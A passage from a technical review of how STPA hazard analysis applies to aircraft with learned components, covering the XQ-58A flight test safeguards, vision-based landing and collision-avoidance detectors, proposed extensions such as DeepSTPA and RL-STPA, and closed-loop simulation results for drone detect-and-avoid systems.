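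The X-62 has since flown with live sensor data, whereas earlier tests used simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, in which an AI agent steered towards a real T-38 jet using data from an infrared sensor. For such a system, the fourth step of STPA has to cover how the sensor finds and loses its target, as well as how a position report can go wrong. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), a Test Pilot School statement, adds that a parallel programme tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their operators set.

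### The XQ-58A, whose network might do anything

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis of the XQ-58A, a real aircraft that was about to fly, whereas Have Leash was a plan. The analysis preceded a July 2023 flight in which the XQ-58A became the first uncrewed aircraft in the US military's largest size class to fly under the control of machine-learning agents. Bowers, then with the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas first presented the analysis in October 2023.

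The agent was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It took in the aircraft's state, the safety limits and information about other objects, and it output a throttle setting, a roll rate and a load factor (how hard to pull up or push down). The aircraft and the agents were developed in separate programmes, and the agents had been trained only in simulation.

The work took three sessions. The first lasted four days, combined STPA training with analysis, and covered the aircraft without its AI. The second lasted five days, included more training, and added the AI. The third lasted two days and covered the AI in more detail. The team concentrated on how people would run the flight test. They treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards could handle whatever it did.

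Command limiters kept each of the agent's commands within a set range. The agent had been trained to stay within speed and altitude limits, and if the aircraft exceeded either, an auto-disable function switched the agent off. Other software then levelled the aircraft and gave control to the remote pilot. The remote pilot could also switch the agent off at any time, and the test team had its own limits for aborting.

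The analysis found that the limiters checked only the size of each command, so several commands could each be within range but unsafe in combination. The limiters also kept no record of past commands, so the agent could roll the aircraft left and right in growing swings without exceeding the limit on any single command. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres.

The auto-disable function had fixed limits that the team could not easily change, so they could test it only by flying the aircraft to its real limits. With adjustable limits, testers could set an artificial floor at a high altitude and check that the agent switches off there. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers early in the design.

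The remaining problem was feedback to the remote pilot, who had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. The recommendation was to show the agent's status unambiguously.

All of these results apply to a camera-based system. A confidence threshold, like a command limiter, checks one item at a time. Every bounding box could pass the threshold while the estimated position alternates between above and below the ownship, so the avoidance logic would reverse its advisory repeatedly. Testers of collision avoidance also need adjustable limits to trigger an advisory with an intruder that will pass at a safe distance. An empty traffic display can mean either that the sky is empty or that the sun has blinded the camera, and a pilot could not tell which from a light that shows only that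 the detector is on.

The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team handled some of the problems with test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. They recommend using STPA during design, when engineers can still change the limiters or the display.

### Where the worst-case assumption stops helping

The worst-case assumption lets engineers work out what the XQ-58A's safeguards would fail to stop without predicting everything its network might do, which nobody could. The results also last longer, because a safeguard that keeps the aircraft above a minimum altitude whatever the agent commands will still do so after someone retrains the agent. That is useful to the 40th Flight Test Squadron, whose pilots also fly modified F-16s that can carry AI agents, according to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026).

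The assumption works because the safeguard has independent information and a safe action to take. The XQ-58A's instruments measure its speed and altitude, and a bad command from the agent does not make those readings less accurate. When the agent goes wrong, the aircraft can usually level off and wait for the remote pilot, but on a collision course, level flight may take it straight into the other aircraft.

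The same assumption, that the detector can output anything, gives almost no guidance when a learned detector is the only source of information about the intruder. The avoidance logic chooses an advisory $a = \pi(z)$ from the detector's output $z$. Under this assumption, the same $z$ can occur when the intruder is above and only a descent is safe, and when it is below and only a climb is safe. The logic gives the same advisory in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one, whatever the rule $\pi$.

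Every unsafe control action in the worked analysis is therefore possible, and no change to the logic can rule out a near mid-air collision. The same conclusion holds for an excellent detector and a useless one, so it does not help in choosing which to fly.

The assumption still helps with hazards that the system can measure without the detector. An altimeter and a terrain map can show that the ground is close, so the designers can forbid descent advisories below a set height. That constraint applies to any detector, whatever it reports, just as the altitude limit on the XQ-58A applies to any agent.

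To protect against the intruder itself, the designers need either another source of information, such as radar, a transponder or a pilot's eyes, or a narrower assumption about the detector. That assumption might limit how far a bounding box can be from the aircraft, or how long the detector can lose an intruder against a given background. STPA can show which limits the avoidance logic depends on, but only tests can show whether the detector stays within them.

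### A camera that looks for a landing pad

In *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off*, Banik, Kim and colleagues (2024), including Leveson and Thomas, analysed a drone that takes off and lands vertically and depends on vision. Software locates the landing pad from camera images of an AprilTag, a printed square pattern on the pad that is similar to a simple QR code.

The researchers expanded the control structure level by level until the vision system appeared as a separate component. They treated "landing pad position" as a control action and found four ways it could be unsafe. The vision system could fail to give a position when the whole marker is visible, give one when the marker is out of sight, give positions in the wrong order, or stop giving them during the landing.

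Some causes are outside the camera. The system uses the drone's estimated altitude to decide when to supply a position from the camera, so an error in that estimate can stop it supplying one while the marker is in full view. Other causes are poor light, an object covering the marker, and a neighbouring marker that gives the position of the wrong pad.

Banik and colleagues propose a second altitude measurement, from an infrared sensor and a beacon on the pad. They would also place several markers of different sizes at known positions, so that the drone can still find the pad if something covers one of them. Each pad would have its own identifying tag. Before the mission, the pilot would check that nothing covers the marker. The pilot would fly only in suitable light, but experiments would still have to determine how much light is needed.

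Many of these remedies change the object the camera has to detect, which is impossible when that object is someone else's aircraft. The closest equivalent to a marker on an intruder is a transponder, but the camera has to detect aircraft that do not carry one. The landing system can also use the pad's approximate location and the marker's known appearance, whereas a collision avoidance detector has to search the sky for aircraft of many shapes when there may be none.

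The list of unsafe actions includes positions that arrive in the wrong order but omits positions that arrive late. It also omits wrong positions given while the correct marker is in view. The paper lists the neighbouring marker as a cause of giving a position when the correct marker is out of sight, but that neighbouring marker could also cause an error when both are visible. In the worked analysis, a position error of this kind led to a climb towards the intruder. Two of STPA's leading developers worked on the paper, so even people experienced with the method can evidently miss important cases within a category.

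Banik and colleagues deliberately keep the detection algorithm general, so their analysis covers when the camera's output matters but not how a learned model's training affects that output. They leave testing the proposed remedies to future work.

### Sense and avoid as a simulated control problem

*Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, an older study of uncrewed aircraft by Downes and Chung, offers one way to handle a detector whose workings are unknown, although the system it studies has no learned component. Downes and Chung planned to combine HAZOP with an approach modelled on STPA, and began by simulating an encounter between an uncrewed aircraft and another that does not coordinate with it.

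Downes and Chung modelled the error in the tracking algorithm's results rather than the algorithm itself. They set upper and lower limits on the error in estimated distance, and treated the threat as probably undetected if the error fell outside them. They could then vary the error up to absurd values, including ones that placed the other aircraft on the wrong side of the encounter. They used a separate delay to represent a slow response. An analyst could do the same with a learned detector without explaining its internal calculations, but would need test data to set realistic limits.

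The simulated aircraft followed the Rules of the Air, which determine who gives way and in which direction to turn. In one encounter, two aircraft started half a nautical mile apart and came within about 449 ft of each other, even though both obeyed the rules. When Downes and Chung changed the starting bearing from 234 to 243 degrees, an emergency manoeuvre overrode the rules and the aircraft came no closer than about 1,788 ft.

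A table of unsafe control actions would probably not show that difference. An analyst could write that a turn is unsafe when too little room remains, but would need the simulation to learn that a change of nine degrees determines whether the emergency manoeuvre begins. The simulation covers only two dimensions and a simplified aircraft, so its distances do not apply to any real system.

### How much a case report can prove

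A case report can establish that a problem exists, and anyone with access to the XQ-58A's control station could check whether the display showed when the agent was in control. McCafferty and Bumgardner (2024), in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, found nearly the same fault on a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320. An indicator showed that the guidance computer was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had done so. The scale model had no neural network, so this problem is not specific to machine learning. The two findings may not be independent, because McCafferty and Bumgardner cite the first XQ-58A presentation and may have known to look for the fault.

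Their analysis covered 33 control actions and identified 73 unsafe ones. These numbers indicate how much work the team did, but the share of problems it found is unknown because nobody knows the total. The team also narrowed the search by leaving out component failures, which an earlier analysis had covered, and removing unsafe control actions that required several failures at once. Bowers and Thomas similarly left out most of the internal design.

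Two teams analyzing the same aircraft separately could roughly estimate how many problems both had missed. If one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that every problem is equally easy to find, and it will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same ones. That is likely with a learned detector, because neither team can look up which aircraft the detector fails to see.

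McCafferty and Bumgardner had an easier problem, because they could look up how their aircraft worked. For example, everyone on the team insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps. After the team consulted the documentation, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code contained a disabled command to move them. Even so, McCafferty and Bumgardner found that STPA could not show whether the team had built the aircraft correctly or chosen suitable batteries. It prompted the team to discuss battery capacity, but did not replace the engineering calculations.

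Case reports also rarely show that another method would have missed the same problems. A pilot rehearsing the XQ-58A flight in a simulator might well have noticed the unclear display. Bowers and Thomas say that STPA found new hazards and gaps, but that it need not be the only method. McCafferty and Bumgardner expect it to identify more risks than a conventional test hazard analysis, but to take significantly more time. They base this on experience, not on a comparison in which two teams analysed the same aircraft separately.

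In Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), about 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from NASA and other aviation authorities, applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The participants did not know what had later gone wrong in service. When the organisers compared the results with those events, they found that STPA had revealed real flaws that the original teams had overlooked.

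This is good evidence that STPA can add to standard methods, but it does not show how often. The exercises were small, and many of the published findings are participants' opinions. As with the audit against SAE J3307, Thomas has a stake in the result. If the organisers chose the systems because something had gone wrong with them, the standard methods had missed at least one problem in each. A fairer test would include systems where those methods had worked well, to see whether STPA found the same problems.

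## What surveys and proposed extensions say about learned components

Most of the teams described so far used STPA largely as its handbook describes and did not analyze the inside of the neural network. Other researchers think STPA itself has to change for systems that learn. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published work in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* and proposed an extension called DeepSTPA.

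### The field in 2023

Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. They dropped those that mentioned STPA only in passing, which left 59, and then dropped duplicates and papers that did not treat STPA and learning as a single topic, which left 31.

All 31 papers derived safety requirements, and four also derived test cases. Seventeen modified STPA, mostly by combining it with another technique, such as fault trees or formal model checking, or by extending it to security or privacy. None analysed the internal workings of a component. Only two, both on self-driving vehicles, modelled how developers build the system as well as how it operates.

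The 31 papers probably overstate how much experience analysts had with learned perception. Their subjects include a smart television and an automatic crane. Eleven are about self-driving road vehicles and one is about drones. The search had no term for neural networks, and it did not find the 2022 Have Leash analysis. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) still knew of only a handful of STPA analyses of AI systems and the social harms those systems can cause.

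### Causes in the data and training

Qi and colleagues argue that operating records are usually enough to explain a fault in a conventional system, but often not in a learned one. For example, if a detector misses a glider, an engineer who studies the flight can see that the detector drew no box around it, but the cause may be that the training images contained no gliders.

DeepSTPA extends the control structure to cover development, adding control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. Qi and colleagues demonstrate it on emergency braking for a car, where a network trained by reinforcement learning decides when to brake. The unsafe control actions they list for developers include leaving a secondary goal out of the reward and setting the training parameters wrongly. Links between the stages let an analyst trace a braking problem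 back to one of these actions.

Qi and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the original STPA cannot identify these actions without the extra loops. Hobbs and colleagues used ordinary STPA on Have Leash and still traced an unsafe command to training that ignored the safety constraints, which they recorded as a cause in the fourth step. The extra loops make such causes harder to overlook, because the analyst has to ask four questions about each development decision, but the original STPA already allows analysts to draw them.

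Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, following the 2018 STPA handbook. They analysed a regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning controller for insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Several of the diagrams cover development, where the controllers are mostly teams. In the sepsis project, for example, the team preparing the data could select a clinical variable that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model would then look accurate in testing but add little on the ward, because it is supposed to give its warning before anyone suspects sepsis.

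Missing feedback between teams came up as a cause in all three projects. Model developers often use data that another group collected at another time, and have no channel back to that group. The same could easily happen with aircraft. AVOIDDS is public, so a drone company could train a detector on it without talking to Smyers and colleagues.

In a control structure for that company, the training team's most important command is "release the detector". STPA's questions produce entries such as "the training team releases the detector when it will fly among gliders and its training images contain none". This is a much better entry than "the detector fails to declare an intruder", because the team can act on it by comparing the aircraft in the images with the aircraft in the airspace. The question about order is also useful, because a team might release a retrained detector after other engineers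 have set the avoidance logic's limits using the old one.

The comparison works only if someone has written down what the images must contain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats this as part of specifying the component. It says designers should state how much training data the component needs and in which ways the data must vary, and a separate team should write its own data requirements for testing. It also suggests having several teams develop requirements independently, because close agreement between them suggests that the requirements are valid.

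Rismani and colleagues point out that developers control the datasets and the architecture but not what the model learns from them, which they sometimes do not understand. The National Academies report gives the example of a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. A detector trained on many images of gliders, all against blue sky, might likewise learn to rely on the sky. Developers who issue the command "train the model" therefore need feedback from tests designed to expose such shortcuts, for instance by changing the background but not the aircraft.

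These extensions add work to the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratios, ten development commands would add 40 unsafe control actions and 160 loss scenarios. The paper proposes having language models do the repetitive parts.

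A team could also do a smaller analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting with the losses that matter most, and cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That study was about keeping services running, so it is evidence that a small STPA can be worth the effort, but not that one can find the gaps in a detector's training.

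### Can an analyst question a layer?

DeepSTPA also analyzes the layers inside the network. An image network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. A convolutional layer slides a small window, the kernel, across its input and calculates a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the distance between positions. One of DeepSTPA's unsafe control actions is using a kernel or stride that is too large, so the layer extracts too little information.

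This is a concern for distant aircraft. If the layers together shrink an image by a factor of 16, an intruder 14 pixels across is less than one cell wide on the resulting grid, which a designer can check before training.

The entry is not an unsafe control action in the handbook's sense, because it has no controller and no precise context. A layer has no goal and no authority over anything, but the developer who chose the stride has both. "The developer sets a total stride of 16 when the detector must find aircraft 14 pixels across" has the right form, and it belongs in the development loops, where the developer is the controller.

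The stride is also unusually easy to interpret. Most of what a network does depends on weights set by training. An analyst can state a layer's arithmetic exactly, but can't call its output unsafe without knowing what the output is for. That would take a requirement such as "this layer must respond to wingtips", and nobody specified one.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts. In the 2025 revision, they judge that this work is still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires. Analysis by layer will become more attractive if that changes, but at present it mostly adds detail to the analyst's diagram.

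The requirements it produces also give reason for doubt. One of the layer-level entries is a gap between the network's estimate of the best action's value and the true value. Its remedies are to vary the training data more, balance exploration against exploitation, replay past experience during training, and add intermediate rewards. These are standard practice in reinforcement learning, and an engineer would probably consider them without any hazard analysis. None of them refers to braking or sets a maximum size for the gap.

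Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with another group's published STPA of emergency braking, using six attributes:

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, learned model |
| Phases covered | Operation | Development, operation |
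| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Difficulty | Low | High |

This is weak evidence because Qi and colleagues, who invented DeepSTPA, did the rating themselves and give no count of hazards or causes for either method. The older analysis describes a minimal system of sensors, controller and actuators, while theirs adds a particular learned agent and its whole development. They call the result unsurprising, because more control actions lead to more unsafe ones. A longer list is better only if the extra entries correspond to things that go wrong. In a fair test, two teams would analyse the same braking system, and their lists would be compared with the failures that occur in trials.

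The ratings for cost and difficulty are easier to believe, since they count against the method. Qi and colleagues also applied DeepSTPA to YOLOv3, an object detector, on an underwater vehicle. That case is closer to detecting aircraft with a camera, but for lack of space they describe it on the project's website instead of in the paper.

### Guide words for a bounding box

Adding the detector's development or its layers to the control structure diagram doesn't change the arrow from the detector to the avoidance logic. STPA classifies problems with the feedback on that arrow as missing, delayed or inadequate feedback. When the feedback is a box around an aircraft, "inadequate" covers many different errors. Applying STPA's four questions to the feedback, as the worked analysis did, helps with missing and mistimed reports but leaves nearly every wrong box in a single row of the table.

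HAZOP's guide words divide that row because the analyst applies them to one property of the box at a time. In an adaptation for the perception of self-driving cars, most of the words keep roughly their original meaning. "No" means that the system fails to identify an object, "as well as" means that it identifies an object that is not there, and "other than" means that it classifies an object wrongly. The adaptation adds "intermittent" for an object that is present in some images and absent from others, or that changes class between images.

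Here are six of the words applied to an intruder's bounding box:

| Guide word | Deviation | What the avoidance logic may do |
|---|---|---|
| Less | The box leaves out the wingtips | Overestimate the range and wait too long |
| As well as | One aircraft gets two boxes | Weigh its advisories against an intruder that does not exist |
| Other than | A second model labels a glider as a bird | Give no advisory, because the software discards the box |
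| Reverse | The boxes shrink as the intruder approaches | Treat the intruder as moving away |
| Early | A box appears while the intruder's path is still unclear | Commit to a direction too soon |
| Intermittent | The box comes and goes | Restart the track each time and never get a good estimate of motion |

The entry for "less" is worth working through. In the simplest scheme, software estimates range from the width of the box:

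$$R = \frac{fW}{w}$$

Here $W$ is the intruder's assumed width, $w$ is the width of the box in pixels, and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The larger of ViSafe's two test intruders is 14 pixels across at 525 m. If the box covers only ten of those pixels, the estimated distance is 735 m. If the box in the next image, an eighth of a second later, covers all 14, the intruder seems to have come 210 m closer, at nearly 1,700 m per second. A filter would smooth out much of this. An analyst who had written only "wrong position" might well have set a limit on the size of each error without considering a sudden change from one error to another.

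Bloomfield and Rushby describe a fatal road accident that is an example of "intermittent" failure. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors first registered the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying the victim as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and the tracker never established a path. "Fails to detect a pedestrian" would be the wrong entry for this accident, because the car had detected something for several seconds.

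Guide words overlap, so "no" and "less" can both lead to a missed aircraft. Applying ten words to five properties of a box (two for position, two for size, one for the score) gives 50 questions, many of them meaningless or repeated. Guide words also do not identify which deviations matter. A false box far off to one side may change nothing, but only someone who knows how the avoidance logic uses boxes can tell. It therefore makes sense to do the STPA first and then apply guide words to the one or two arrows that carry the detector's output.

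The perception version of HAZOP also needs a harder test. Its worked examples are lane centring and cruise control, and its guide words draw on malfunctions that had already happened, so naturally they describe those malfunctions well. It would be stronger evidence if a team used the guide words to predict an error that later appeared in trials.

Bloomfield and Rushby want more guide words for AI, such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". "Is a lie" and "is offensive" are plainly meant for systems that produce language. "Is biased" would be useful for a detector, since it prompts the analyst to ask which kinds of aircraft the detector misses more often.

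### Searching for the conditions that matter

A learned component can work reliably in one setting and poorly in another, as ViSafe did with intruders above and below the horizon. STPA relies on the analyst to think of the settings that matter, while *RL-STPA* looks for them by experiment. It is designed for agents trained by reinforcement learning that turn sensor readings directly into actions, so there is no separate planner or controller to draw in the control structure.

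The analyst divides the mission into phases instead. The agent still trains on the whole mission, because it may learn strategies that span several phases, but the analyst evaluates it one phase at a time, asking STPA's four questions about each. Simulations then vary conditions such as wind, fog, sensor noise and delay to find where the agent fails. The results lead to limits on where the agent may operate or changes to its training, and the cycle starts again.

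The example is a small simulated drone delivering a package through a forest. It senses obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and it must stay at least 0.25 m from them. The phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The paper gives results for the second, with a single tree in the way:

| Wind (m per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
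| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The rate was 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Most failures came from avoiding the obstacle with too little or too much force.

A desk analysis would surely list strong wind as a possible cause, but it could not show that the problem starts at wind speeds between 4.5 and 9 m/s.

The paper concludes that the agent is safe to deploy with obstacles like those in training and wind of up to 4.5 m per second, but its own results contradict this. Even in still air with one tree, the drone broke the 0.25 m limit, and the analysis lists breaking that limit as a hazard. At 4.5 m per second, the agent fails 5 per cent of the time. The still-air figure also comes from only 20 flights, and an agent that fails 14 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 20 flights without a failure.

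The table of unsafe control actions in *RL-STPA* also has a gap. Its row for actions that stop too soon or last too long lists avoidance that is too weak, which the handbook would class as a command of the wrong size. The table therefore has no entry for a drone that stops avoiding the tree too early, the kind of entry that led to the false "clear of conflict" in the worked analysis.

After the tests, the researchers added training stages with increasing wind, three million steps at each level, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. Feeding hazards back into training is one of the method's three main contributions, but they leave the results to future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether it helps.

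Dividing an encounter into phases would still suit a camera-based system. The detector first has to find a distant intruder, then follow it through a manoeuvre, and perhaps find it again after losing it. Recall averaged over all images would hide a weakness in the second phase.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. *RL-STPA* lists eight kinds of disturbance. Five levels of each would give 390,625 combinations, or almost eight million flights at 20 flights per combination. The published example varies only wind and the arrangement of trees. The loss scenarios from an ordinary STPA are a sensible guide to which combinations to test. They can include combinations that a grid of weather settings would not, such as the ownship climbing and the intruder's background changing from sky to terrain.

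Bloomfield and Rushby suggest another way to handle variation, which is to divide the operating conditions into narrow domains, each with its own simple safeguard. This requires reliably recognising which domain applies. Part of that is easy for a camera on an aircraft, because the aircraft's pitch and roll determine roughly where the horizon falls in the image, independently of the detector. The avoidance logic could therefore treat an empty report from below the horizon as much weaker evidence than one from above it.

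### Does STPA need to change?

The argument for leaving STPA unchanged is that a learned detector is one more source of wrong process models. A detector can give the avoidance logic wrong information about a glider, just as a wheel-speed sensor can give the brake computer wrong information on a wet runway. In both cases the controller acts correctly for the process model it has, and analysts already look for the causes of wrong process models in STPA's fourth step.

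*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) is close to this position. It applies STPA to software that contains learned models. It assumes that a model will sometimes produce faulty information and adds controllers around it, such as output checks, redundant sensors and human oversight. The analyst then repeats STPA on the new structure, because the added controllers can be unsafe too. In one of the paper's examples, an output check suppresses correct answers. ViSafe's second model is a controller of this kind, and the corresponding unsafe action is rejecting a real aircraft.

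People who have applied STPA to systems with learned components report mostly favourable experiences. Rismani and colleagues asked whether opaque models and uncertain capabilities would force major changes to the method, and found that its concepts and steps readily apply with a few adaptations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, whose analyses of a learned system that monitors drug prescriptions and of face recognition in criminal justice found previously unrecognised social and technical hazards.

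The argument holds completely for the consequences of a detector's errors. The worked analysis found the late advisory, the climb into the intruder and the false "clear of conflict" without including control loops for training or looking inside the network.

It holds much less well for causes. An engineer can use the physics of a wet runway to predict when a wheel-speed sensor will give the brake computer a wrong reading. For the detector, the explanation tends to stop at "the detector misses the intruder", or at best "because its training images lacked gliders". Only tests can show whether the detector does miss gliders, at what range and against which background.

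Learned detectors also differ from most sensors in how they fail, because every drone that carries the same trained model has the same weaknesses. Two such drones meeting in haze may each fail to see the other, so it would be a serious mistake to count the second drone's detector as a backup for the first.

Bloomfield and Rushby take a position between the two sides. They recommend STPA for finding failures that arise from interactions across a whole system and its users. But they also consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of ordinary component failures, and they list new hazard analysis methods for AI as urgent research. If a learned perception component often fails by missing aircraft, the rate of misses matters, and STPA was not designed to estimate it.

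The car industry has tended to add methods rather than choose between them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, discusses ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 standard for AI in road vehicles. The paper lists STPA alongside fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and other methods for analysing the AI system. The standard also calls for a separate safety analysis of the dataset, with two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the data requirements that follow from it.

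The main example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it misidentifies a nearby road as the motorway, the car may offer the feature where the driver still needs to steer. Under the older standard for electrical and electronic faults, this function received no safety rating, for the stated reason that the driver remains responsible. A second assessment, under a standard for systems that work as built but not well enough, rated the same severity and controllability and found a risk that needed further work. Because STPA is a worst-case method, it would have kept this case in the analysis from the start.

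Numerical limits for such software are hard to set consistently. As a proof of concept, Abbaspour and colleagues require the software to be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also require it to produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If it classifies the road at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits can agree only if a long run of wrong answers counts as a single error. A requirement for an aircraft detector would also need to define how errors are counted, since 20 missed frames in a row are far more dangerous than 20 scattered ones.

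On balance, STPA's four steps need little change, and the useful extensions are those that turn an entry into something a data or test team can act on. For example, the false "clear of conflict" entry calls for image sequences in which an intruder's background changes from sky to terrain as the ownship climbs. The sequences should cover each type of aircraft the ownship may meet and each kind of ground it will fly over. DeepSTPA's development loops would make someone responsible for collecting them, and the term "intermittent" would be a cue to record how long each dropout lasts. Analysis by layer would add nothing for this entry.

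Such a list of aircraft and backgrounds can still be incomplete without its writers knowing. The National Academies report concludes that nobody can check before deployment whether the training data vary in every way that will matter, and that machine-learned perception will never be perfect. It therefore calls for an outer loop, in which the system detects unfamiliar objects in service and engineers collect new data and retrain the model. The component that flags unfamiliar objects is also learned and makes mistakes. Each retraining also changes the detector that the original analysis assumed, so the control action "release the retrained detector" belongs in the control structure from the beginning.

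## Simulation experiments on detector errors

STPA records a missed intruder the same way whether it leads to a near mid-air collision half the time or once in a thousand times. Closed-loop simulation can estimate how often it does. The simulator gives the avoidance logic an image or a simulated detection, moves the ownship as the logic commands, and repeats the cycle from the new positions. After thousands of encounters, the analyst counts how many ended in a near mid-air collision.

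A fixed set of test images cannot provide this count, because some errors do far more harm than others. Katz (2023) contrasts two rules in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*. The first covers single decisions and requires the ownship to descend whenever the intruder is above it and both are in level flight. The second covers whole encounters and requires that the aircraft not collide. A system that calls for one climb in a long series of descents breaks the first rule but may well satisfy the second.

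Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio:

$$R(P) = \frac{C(P)}{C(P_0)}$$

Here $C(P)$ is the number of encounters that end in a collision or an unsafe approach with avoidance system $P$, and $C(P_0)$ is the number when the ownship takes no avoiding action. A ratio of 0.1 means that a tenth as many collisions occur with the system as without it, including any that the system causes.

### Collisions that the system causes

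The most recent experiment comes from Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery company. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) simulated each of 10,000 encounters twice, with and without avoidance. The intruders were helicopters, aeroplanes, ultralights and hot-air balloons. All their paths except the balloons' came from statistical models that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from real traffic.

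The simulation uses a statistical model of the drone's detector instead of images. Ten times a second, the model either detects the intruder or misses it, with the same detection rate as the real detector at that distance. Each detection includes a position error that follows the real system's error statistics. The drone's own tracking software then processes the detections and decides whether to manoeuvre.

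Callari and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the direction. The simpler policy steers directly away from the point where the intruder will probably pass. The other accounts for cameras measuring direction well but distance badly. Distance errors shift the intruder's estimated position and distort its estimated velocity along the line of sight, so the predicted passing points spread out near a plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight. The second policy steers at right angles to this plane, so if both aircraft are flying level, the drone climbs or descends.

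| Outcome | Away from the predicted point | Away from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided a collision | 947 | 955 |
| Caused a collision | 48 | 9 |
| Collision with or without avoidance | 33 | 25 |
| No collision either way | 8,972 | 9,011 |
| Risk ratio | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drone would have avoided the 48 collisions in the second row if it had done nothing, so they correspond to the climb into the intruder in the worked analysis. Changing one rule in the avoidance logic cut collisions from 81 to 34. Both policies received the same simulated detector errors, so the reduction came entirely from the logic. This supports treating the detector as a sensor in STPA and writing the constraint for the avoidance logic.

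The better policy outperforms the simpler one only when there is enough room to climb and descend. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room from 30 m to 15 m, its risk ratio was 12.7 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for the simpler policy.

The risk ratio also depends on which encounters are in the sample. Balloons account for 566 of the 980 collisions without avoidance, and both policies avoided all but one of them. Without the balloons, the ratios rise to 19 and 8 per cent. The number of harmless encounters matters too, because the system can cause a collision only in an encounter that would otherwise be harmless. The sample has about nine harmless encounters for each one that would end in a collision without avoidance. If it had 100 harmless encounters of the same kind for each, the ratios would be 57 and 13 per cent.

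### Rendered images and real hardware

For ViSafe, Kapoor and colleagues built a digital copy of their test airfield and sent the rendered camera images to the same type of computer that flies on the drone. They combined ten weather and lighting conditions with three encounter geometries and two intruder positions, above and below the horizon, and ran each combination 200 times.

All 12,000 runs broke the set safety distance without avoidance, and 6,071 of them (51 per cent) still did so with ViSafe. The failure rate was 55 per cent for head-on encounters, 52 per cent for crossing ones and 44 per cent for overtaking. It varied much more with position relative to the horizon, from 10 per cent above it to 91 per cent below. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the system fails to establish a consistent track when the background changes quickly, and that the detector may have learned shortcuts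 from its training images.

Flight tests showed the same pattern, with no failures in six flights above the horizon and four in six below. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the simulation reliably predicts real performance. The flights are consistent with that conclusion but too few to establish it. If the true failure rate below the horizon were 91 per cent, four or fewer failures in six flights would happen about one time in ten.

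### How AVOIDDS is built

AVOIDDS is older than both of these experiments, and anyone can download it. Smyers and colleagues generated its 72,000 images with X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator. Because the simulator supplies the intruder's exact position, software could draw the box around each aircraft without human labelling. The images are divided equally among six cloud conditions, three aircraft types and the areas around four US airports (Palo Alto, Reno, Boston and Oshkosh). The time of day ranges from 08:00 to 17:00, and the intruder can be anywhere in the camera's view.

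Smyers and colleagues trained two YOLOv8 detectors. They trained the baseline on 64,800 images covering every condition and used the other 7,200 for testing. They trained the alternative on only 6,944 images, all from Palo Alto before 15:00 with little cloud. Comparing the two shows how a detector performs in conditions missing from its training.

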